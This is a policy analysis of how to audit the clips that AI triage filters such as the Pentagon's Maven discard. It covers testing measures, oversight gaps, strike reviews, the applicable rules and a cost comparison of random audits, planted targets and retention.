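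The testers measured precision, recall and how closely the model's boxes matched the correct ones. The last measure, intersection over union, divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or 33%. Testers choose the minimum overlap that counts as a find. At 50%, a common choice, a vehicle boxed this way would count as a miss, although an analyst looking at the model's box would probably have seen it. Another measure, mean average precision, averages a model's results over many thresholds and all the kinds of object it looks for, so a model that handles cars and trucks well can score high while missing most launchers.

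Laboratory integration tests came next, then flights with the model running. The flights would have worked as planted-target tests if the testers knew which vehicles were on the ground, but the case study doesn't describe the targets or give the share of them the software found.

The Pentagon had set no formal performance requirements, so a model entered service when Maven's team and users agreed that it had done well enough in operational conditions, although the users would have seen few of its misses.

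The tests did stop one bad model. In 2019 or 2020 an updated version of a model already in use scored worse than its predecessor, and more testing didn't change the result. Users needed the update immediately, and the team could have assumed that its own tests were at fault, but it held the update back. It then learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements had not tested the update enough. Comparing two versions on the same data is a good way to catch a model that has got worse. (Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, sat on the committee that wrote the study, so this is partly an insider's account.)

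Common standards for testing AI developed slowly. By December 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office had still not issued test templates. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends measuring "calibrated trust", meaning whether people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office that published the guidebook, describes the methods for assessing these systems as "still emerging".

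The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models since 2022, announced a pilot programme in June 2024 to accredit AI models for geospatial work. In the announcement, the agency promised a standard evaluation but did not specify pass marks.

In military software, accreditation usually refers to security. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the alliance's version reached full operating capability on 22 June 2026, after earning full security accreditation for classified networks. The accreditation shows that NATO considers the system safe to run on those networks, but it doesn't measure how many vehicles the system misses. NATO also tested the platform throughout 2025 and in an exercise that ended in May 2026. According to a German general, the exercise tested features that automated the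 scripting of events and the opposing side's responses, neither of which involves detecting targets.

The American equivalent is an authority to operate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called that approval a bottleneck in September 2026. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that his office is trying out AI to speed it up.

### Checking what appears on the screen

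CSIS describes the review of labels in Maven Smart System as quick and straightforward. If the platform logs each confirmation or rejection, an agency can calculate precision for any week, region or kind of target with almost no extra work. But a model retrained only on confirmed detections gets no examples of the targets it missed, so it will tend to keep missing similar ones.

Other software uses the same detections. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Katrina Manson that large language models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A language model might find that trucks visit a warehouse every Tuesday. But if the detector missed the trucks, the language model could report that the warehouse was quiet, and nothing in its data would show the error.

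Some intelligence products go out without anyone checking even the items the algorithm kept. In June 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun distributing some intelligence made from a standard template with "no human hands" involved.

Published accuracy figures are rare. The best known for Maven are the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 figures for tanks, about 60% overall and under 30% in snow. The corps didn't publish the number of tanks or explain what counted as an error. If errors included both missed tanks and tanks mislabelled as trucks, the 60% is a kind of recall, and the software missed up to 40% of the tanks. If the corps counted only tanks the software had already detected, the figure doesn't measure what the software discarded.

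In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a worse result for a different system, an experimental program that looked for missiles. When the sensor's angle differed from the one in its training data, the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers. A filter this overconfident could also give real targets scores close to zero, and a review of near-threshold clips would miss them.

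Officials more often publish figures for speed. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. It also cites an assessment that about 20 people using the platform matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley said commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with targets already marked. All three figures could be accurate whether the software found 95% of the real targets or 50%.

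Labelling training data is probably the routine work that comes closest to reviewing discards. People who mark every vehicle in raw footage see what a filter would have hidden. If they labelled a random sample of recent footage, testers could audit the current model by running it on the same footage. But labellers have good reason to choose footage full of vehicles, since a model learns little from empty road. Results from such footage can't be scaled up to everything the sensors collect.

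### Who oversees Maven

Maven began under the Pentagon's intelligence office. In 2022 the Biden administration split the work between NGA, which took over the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the AI office take over all oversight of the platform within 30 days, and that the platform become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget.

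The memo concerned the platform, and CSIS doesn't report that the models moved too. If the models stayed at NGA, one organisation makes the detector, another does the screening, and the commands that fly the drones may hold the recordings. Auditing the discards would require the detector's scores from the first, the analysts' decisions from the second and the video from the third, and each could reasonably assume that another was responsible for the audit.

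The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven, but the final report is classified. The public listing for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* dates the report to fiscal 2026 and shows one recommendation, which is also classified. The recommendation isn't marked as significant and remains open, which usually means that the agency hasn't finished acting on it. "Integration" could refer to budgets and staffing as easily as to accuracy, so the listing doesn't show whether anyone has checked the discards.

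The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is the Pentagon official who independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, has no chapter on Maven. The office may still have examined Maven, because some of its work is classified. It sent Congress two reports on the Joint Fires Network, a companion platform to Maven.

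The annual report warns that measuring the performance and risk of AI systems takes people with expertise in software integration and data analytics, but the office has lost many of its staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

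The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because testing had finished or the programme had ended, so the drop overstates the effect of the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August 2025 the office was too short-staffed to send anyone to observe a cyber test of the Pentagon's office software.

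GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, though Defense News notes that GAO didn't identify a case where this had happened. DOT&E planned to study which skills the Pentagon's testers had lost in the cuts. Even at full strength, the office wouldn't be the obvious choice to audit discards every week, because it evaluates systems at particular stages. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports for fiscal 2025, it also didn't have enough data for a full assessment.

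### What reviews of strikes examine

Early in the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Critics suspected AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed outdated human intelligence. The school lay inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the US had built up over decades. Satellite images showed newly added walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

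Those sources also described how planned targets are reviewed. Military lawyers examine the target list, and people look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti couldn't establish whether anyone asked for this comparison in Minab.

In this process the software checks for changes only after a person becomes suspicious, and a reviewer with an old description of the site and one current image has little reason to suspect anything. The images that showed the new walls were in effect discarded, because nobody showed them to the reviewer. If the software ran the comparison on every site on the list, a person would no longer have to become suspicious first. This would also create a new triage filter, because construction, shadows and seasons change most sites, and someone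 would have to set a threshold for which changes reviewers see.

Albergotti is therefore too confident in concluding that AI would probably not have made this error. A change detector might have flagged the walls or scored them as routine building work. His account came out within weeks of the strike and relies largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had an interest in clearing the software. But the explanation is plausible for a fixed site chosen long before the war.

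Maven played a more direct part in a strike in Syria in October 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, draws on Manson's book for its account of the software's role. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American sensors were trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said the three were on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

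The software succeeded in this case if judged only by its recall for vehicles, because it found a vehicle that people had overlooked. The fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat. Checks of displayed items are meant to catch this kind of mistake, and an audit of discards would not have helped.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven's models arrived in December 2017 after training on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. He found that civilian harm rose after their introduction and found no evidence that they had reduced it. His findings fairly challenge claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but they are weaker evidence that the software caused the increase. President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the military's count of strikes rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. The military also keeps secret how many strikes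 used Maven, so outsiders can't compare those with the rest.

Strike reviews start with an attack that took place, so they mostly examine false alarms. The typical miss, a launcher that nobody saw, leads to no strike and no review. Misses can still kill civilians when the software fails to mark a person standing near a target. Investigators could count these misses by running the model on the video of each disputed strike and comparing the boxes it draws with the people visible in the footage.

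### What the rules require

Several sets of rules cover military and intelligence uses of AI. The table lists the main public ones.

| Rules | Do they cover triage software? | Most relevant requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (2023 version) | Only as part of a weapon | Realistic testing, repeated after changes |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Yes | Auditable methods and data sources, testing throughout a system's life |
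| US intelligence agencies' AI ethics framework (2020) | Yes, as guidance | Records of versions and testing, periodic review |
| UK directive JSP 936 on dependable AI (2024) | Yes | Documented risk assessment and testing, a named senior officer responsible |
| NATO principles for responsible use of AI (2021) | Yes | Traceability, testing throughout a system's life |

None of these rules appears to require anyone to examine the data that software rejects. The testing and review requirements are broad enough to include such checks, but an agency that tested a model on stored images and then tracked only its false alarms could reasonably claim to comply.

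The directive on weapons defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that point out possible targets to their operators, so it could cover a detector built into an armed drone's targeting system. But it excludes unarmed platforms, and it probably does not cover a separate analysis system such as Maven, even when a commander uses that system to order a strike.

After the Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020, Maven's testers had to check models against them, according to the National Academies' case study. The "traceable" principle covers how people build and document a system, including its data sources and design. An investigator could use such records to check whether the training images included launchers under netting. But the principle doesn't mention clips' scores or the threshold in force, which the investigator would need to explain a particular miss.

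The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, an older American rule on standards for analysis, may come closest to covering discards, although it wasn't written about AI. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how complete the information is. An analyst who reports that no launchers entered a valley last week should therefore explain that software chose which video anyone watched. The analyst should also give the software's recall in that valley, which requires an estimate of what it discarded there.

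## Which checks are worth their cost?

An agency has to use analysts' time to measure a filter's recall, and how long they take to find each miss depends mostly on where they look. In the worked example, 30 of the 40 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scored discards, and the other ten are scattered through the remaining 960,000.

| What people watch | Clips per real target | Hours per real target |
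| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips the filter flagged | 56 | 1 |
| Footage from the hours before a known bombing | 120 | 2 |
| The 20,000 discards just under the threshold | 667 | 11 |
| A random sample of all discards | 24,500 | 408 |
| The other 960,000 discards | 96,000 | 1,600 |

The bombing figure comes from the earlier example of a search after an explosion, which is possible only if the recording still exists. Retention has no row in the table because keeping recordings doesn't by itself lead to any finds.

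The table also has no row for planted targets, because they don't turn up real ones, but they can reveal faults with little work. If a tester needs an hour to paste a realistic launcher into video, and the filter misses one in ten, the agency spends an average of ten hours per miss found.

*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers customs officers who learn that one of the 5,000 containers on a ship holds something illegal. If they search in random order, they will open about 2,500 containers on average before they find it. If they start with the riskiest, they will open fewer containers on average, provided the risk profiles are informative.

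### The case for lowering the threshold

An analyst could fairly object that time spent on discards is taken from live targets, and that an agency with hours to spare should lower the threshold. Suppose it can pay for another 333 hours a week. If people spend them watching the band just under the threshold, they find 30 more targets, and recall rises from 90% to 97.5%. If they spend the same hours watching 20,000 randomly drawn discards, they will most likely find one miss or none. Analysts can also see the band's targets while the launcher is still there.

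The RAND model of analysts' time supports the objection. Ish and colleagues treat viewing time as an investment and useful items as the return. While flagged items remain, the return on each one reviewed equals the filter's precision. It drops sharply once the analyst moves on to unflagged items. If an agency always set the threshold to flag as many items as its analysts could view, they would never watch a randomly chosen discard.

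How much an audit takes from live targets depends on whether analysts finish their queue. An audit of 1,000 discards a week takes 17 hours. If analysts already open every flagged clip, those hours could otherwise have gone to the band under the threshold, where they would have found one or two targets. If flagged clips are going unopened, the same hours would have found about 18. (The loss is smaller if analysts open the highest-scored clips first, because the unopened ones are then the least promising.)

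The audit's seventeen hours are a small part of the whole effort. RAND's 2012 study of Air Force video counted 30 video analysts for a single round-the-clock drone patrol. At that rate, the about 100 cameras producing the worked example's million clips would need 3,000 analysts, while the audit would take less than half of one person's working week.

The benefit of lowering the threshold also falls quickly. If the ten remaining misses are spread evenly, the next 20,000 clips would contain 0.2 targets on average, so a second reduction would take 1,600 hours per target. Analysts would notice that they were finding fewer targets, but they would learn nothing about the clips still hidden. An unfamiliar vehicle that scores near zero would stay hidden after both reductions.

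### When knowing the filter's faults pays

An audit can be worth the resources it uses if it exposes a fault that the agency then repairs, because the repaired filter finds more targets every week afterwards. The agency can calculate whether this happens often enough to justify auditing.

Suppose an opponent fields a vehicle that the filter scores near zero, and the agency watches 1,000 random discards a week, which takes 867 hours a year. The agency would have found 78 targets if it had spent those hours on the band under the threshold, or 936 if it had spent them on flagged clips that nobody had time to open. Assume that the vehicle appears from the start of the year, nobody notices it in any other way, and one find is enough to start a repair. The repair takes five weeks, and the repaired filter catches half of the vehicle's appearances.

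| Clips a week that show the vehicle | Average wait for the first find | Targets recovered that year | Chance of such a vehicle at which the audit pays, if analysts finish their queue | The same, if flagged clips go unopened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 3 weeks | 8,800 | 1% | 11% |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 1,800 | 4% | 51% |
| 40 | 25 weeks | 510 | 15% | Never |
| 10 | Nearly 2 years | 47 | Never | Never |

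An agency that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new vehicle is appearing in 100 clips a week should therefore run the audit if its analysts finish their queue, and otherwise spend those hours on the queue. For a vehicle that appears in ten clips a week, random audits of this size are a waste of time.

Assuming that nobody would otherwise notice favours the audit. If an incident would have exposed the vehicle after 12 weeks, the break-even chance for auditing 100 clips a week rises from 4% to about 33%. Sampling high-scoring discards more heavily would not help find such a vehicle.

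Tax collectors face the same choice. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study done with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes how the agency picks about 15,000 tax returns a year by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax, spot new kinds of evasion and train a scoring system that helps choose which other returns to audit.

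Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing tax returns to audit. Always picking the returns that looked most profitable did well on revenue, which supports the objection. But it gave a badly biased estimate of unpaid tax, and adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias. They also tested a method that favours risky returns but gives others a known chance of selection. It brought in comparable revenue and gave an unbiased, though noisier, estimate.

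The comparison with tax audits makes a drone audit look better than it is. A random sample of thousands of tax returns contains enough errors to train a model. A random sample of 15,000 discards would contain 0.6 misses on average, so an agency could use it to find a common fault but not to train a filter.

An agency can get more from the same number of staff hours by scheduling checks for when faults are likely. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024) describes software that learns from a person's labels whether a detector's data look normal. In a simulation of 2,000 steps, the researchers changed what normal data looked like halfway through. Accuracy dropped, then recovered as the software learned from new labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, the system came to request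 human input mainly at the start of training and after conditions changed.

That system requests help when it is uncertain, so the method would miss a filter that is confidently wrong. An agency could instead time its larger reviews to its own changes, since it knows when it installs a new model or moves its drones to a new region. It could review 10,000 discards in the week after each of four such changes and 250 in every other week, which adds up to the same 52,000 a year as the usual 1,000 a week. If a vehicle appears in 100 clips in a given week, a 10,000-clip review has a 64% chance of including it, compared with 10% for a 1,000-clip review. Opponents don't announce their changes, though, and at 250 clips a week, finding that vehicle would take about 40 weeks on average.

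Reviewers could also watch several clips at once. RAND recounts British tests from the 1970s in which people watched staged prison footage for suspicious behaviour. They spotted every incident with one screen, 83 to 84% with four or nine screens, and 64% or less with 16. A reviewer who watched nine discarded clips at a time and caught 84% of the targets would find a miss in about 54 hours instead of 408.

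The prison researchers advised watching only one picture where nothing may be missed. An audit can tolerate missed targets if the agency knows how often reviewers miss them. But a running prisoner is much easier to see than a small truck filmed from the air, and false alarms rose considerably with more screens, so the agency would have to repeat the test on its own footage. Analysts could also watch several pictures at once when viewing the band, so both tasks would take less time, but the method wouldn't change which one finds more targets.

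### Which failures each check can find

Cost per miss is a poor guide when a check can't find the kind of failure the agency has. The table compares the four checks across five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Random audit | Retention | Re-screening | Planted targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak signal near the threshold | Yes, but slowly, unless the sample favours high scores | Helps, because analysts can try a lower threshold on old clips | Yes, because a lower threshold brings up most of these misses | Yes, because testers can use ever fainter targets until the filter fails |
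| New type of target | Yes, if it is common, because the draw ignores the filter's scores | Helps, because a later model can search old clips for it | Yes, once someone can describe it | Only if testers have one or can imitate it |
| Wrong filter setting | Yes, if the setting hides many targets | Helps only if the agency keeps data from before the filter | Yes, because analysts can replay the data with the setting changed | Yes, if testers plant the kind of target that the setting hides |
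| Broken sensor or software | Partly, because reviewers may notice blank or frozen video | Helps, because gaps in the recordings reveal an outage | Software faults only, because lost data can't be searched | Yes, quickly, because a target that should appear doesn't |
| Deliberate concealment | Rarely, because the disguise may fool reviewers too | Helps once someone has learned the trick | Yes, but only after something exposes the trick | Only for tricks that testers think of |

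Planted targets are the best way to detect breakdowns. A working filter that finds 90% of planted launchers has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, so planting one a day would expose a filter that had stopped working within about three days. A random audit could run for weeks without revealing the failure. Counting each camera's flagged clips takes even less work, because nobody has to view them. If 100 cameras produce 20,000 flagged clips a week, each should produce about 200, though those in quiet areas will produce fewer. If a camera's count suddenly falls to zero, an engineer should inspect it.

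Concealment is the hardest failure to catch. If a new kind of netting hides launchers in 100 clips a week, and reviewers recognise them in only 25 of those clips, the average wait for a first find is about 40 weeks, compared with ten if reviewers recognised them in every clip.

Planted targets depend on what testers already know, which may be little in war. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that combat data are scarce and that deception and gaps in sensor coverage can skew what military AI produces. Ish and colleagues leave attacks on the system out of their model, and say that agencies should consider such attacks before deploying a system. The return on analysts' time in their model therefore applies to an opponent who isn't trying to beat the filter.

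### What a miss costs

Some organisations can put a price on a miss. In their cost model, Ish and colleagues assign a value to each of the four possible outcomes (a target shown, a target missed, an empty item shown and an empty item discarded), multiply each value by how often the outcome occurs, and add up the results. An advertiser can do this easily, because showing an advert to the wrong person wastes the price of the advert and showing it to the right one earns the profit on a sale.

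In a missile warning system, a false alarm interrupts the base's work, but a miss can kill people. In their RAND study, Ish and colleagues describe these harms as "not even in the same units". Instead of pricing a miss, they calculate how many useful items remain unfound for each amount of viewing time and let whoever runs the mission choose how much time to spend. With their demonstration software, reviewing 20% of the items catches about 90% of the useful ones, and catching nearly all of them takes twice as long.

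CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns against judging a system by its technical scores alone, since they may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Another RAND study, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), recommends choosing separate measures for each military process. The value of a random audit depends heavily on the mission.

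When the mission is to count trucks on a supply road, no single truck matters much. If analysts find 240 trucks in a week and the filter's recall is 60%, they can divide 240 by 0.6 and report about 400. A filter with poor recall is good enough as long as the agency knows the recall and it stays the same. If recall falls to 45% without anyone noticing and traffic stays the same, the analysts will find 180 trucks, report 300, and wrongly conclude that traffic has dropped by a quarter. An occasional random audit is more useful for this mission than finding a few more trucks.

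If the mission is to warn a base of an approaching launcher, the base should lower the threshold and have a person check each clip before anyone sounds an alarm. The person is needed because the band just under the threshold contains 19,970 empty clips a week, or about two a minute. The base should also plant targets daily to learn whether the warning system is working that night. A random audit is much less useful here, because an accurate recall figure won't protect the base, but it does show how much to trust a screen with no detections.

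Ish and colleagues ask what analysts should conclude from an absence of imagery when a machine has processed most of the images. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20% chance that a launcher is hiding in a valley, and the filter shows nothing there. If the filter catches 90% of such launchers, the chance falls to 2.4%. If it catches only 45%, the chance is still 12%. A commander who sends troops through the valley believing the 90% figure, when the true one is 45%, runs five times the risk he thinks he is running.

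### Late finds, false alarms and secrecy

Reviewers who find a launcher in last month's video are too late to warn anyone about it, but a warning about a trench or a warehouse may still be useful. What they find may also help repair the filter, and a quicker repair is worth more. Operators can correct a wrong setting in minutes, as NORAD's did with its radar gates. Teaching the filter to recognize an unfamiliar vehicle takes longer, because developers need images of it to retrain the model. In the earlier example of a vehicle that appears in 100 clips a week, a five-week repair means missing about 250 targets that the repaired filter would have caught.

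Developers may be able to shorten the delay. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a factory inspection system that compares each product with stored examples of normal ones. When it misjudges an item, a quality engineer can correct the stored examples without retraining the model. Factory cameras usually record similar products in similar light, so this method may not work on aerial video, where the background keeps changing.

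Some repairs will come too late however fast the developers work. If the first find takes ten weeks on average and the repair takes five, an opponent who changes disguise every twelve weeks will usually have moved on before the new filter is ready. The agency would then do better to spend the hours on the queue and on planting examples of disguises its testers think might come next.

Storage costs little compared with people's time, but false alarms can do serious harm if someone acts on them. If analysts mistake one empty clip in 10,000 for a target, lowering the threshold to send them 20,000 more clips a week adds about two false targets a week, or 100 a year. These hardly matter in a count of trucks, but in a strike cell one of them could be a family's car. Within days of NORAD starting to search for slower objects, its missiles had hit harmless ones. A false target in an audit of old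 video is much less dangerous because nobody is waiting to fire on it, though it could lead the agency to loosen a filter that was working well.

An accurate audit report also shows how to get past the filter. An opponent who obtained it would know which vehicles to use and how to cover them, so an agency will want to restrict who reads it. Developers still need the missed clips for retraining, so the agency can give them the clips and share the overall miss rate and its breakdown by vehicle type only with the few officials who set the threshold.
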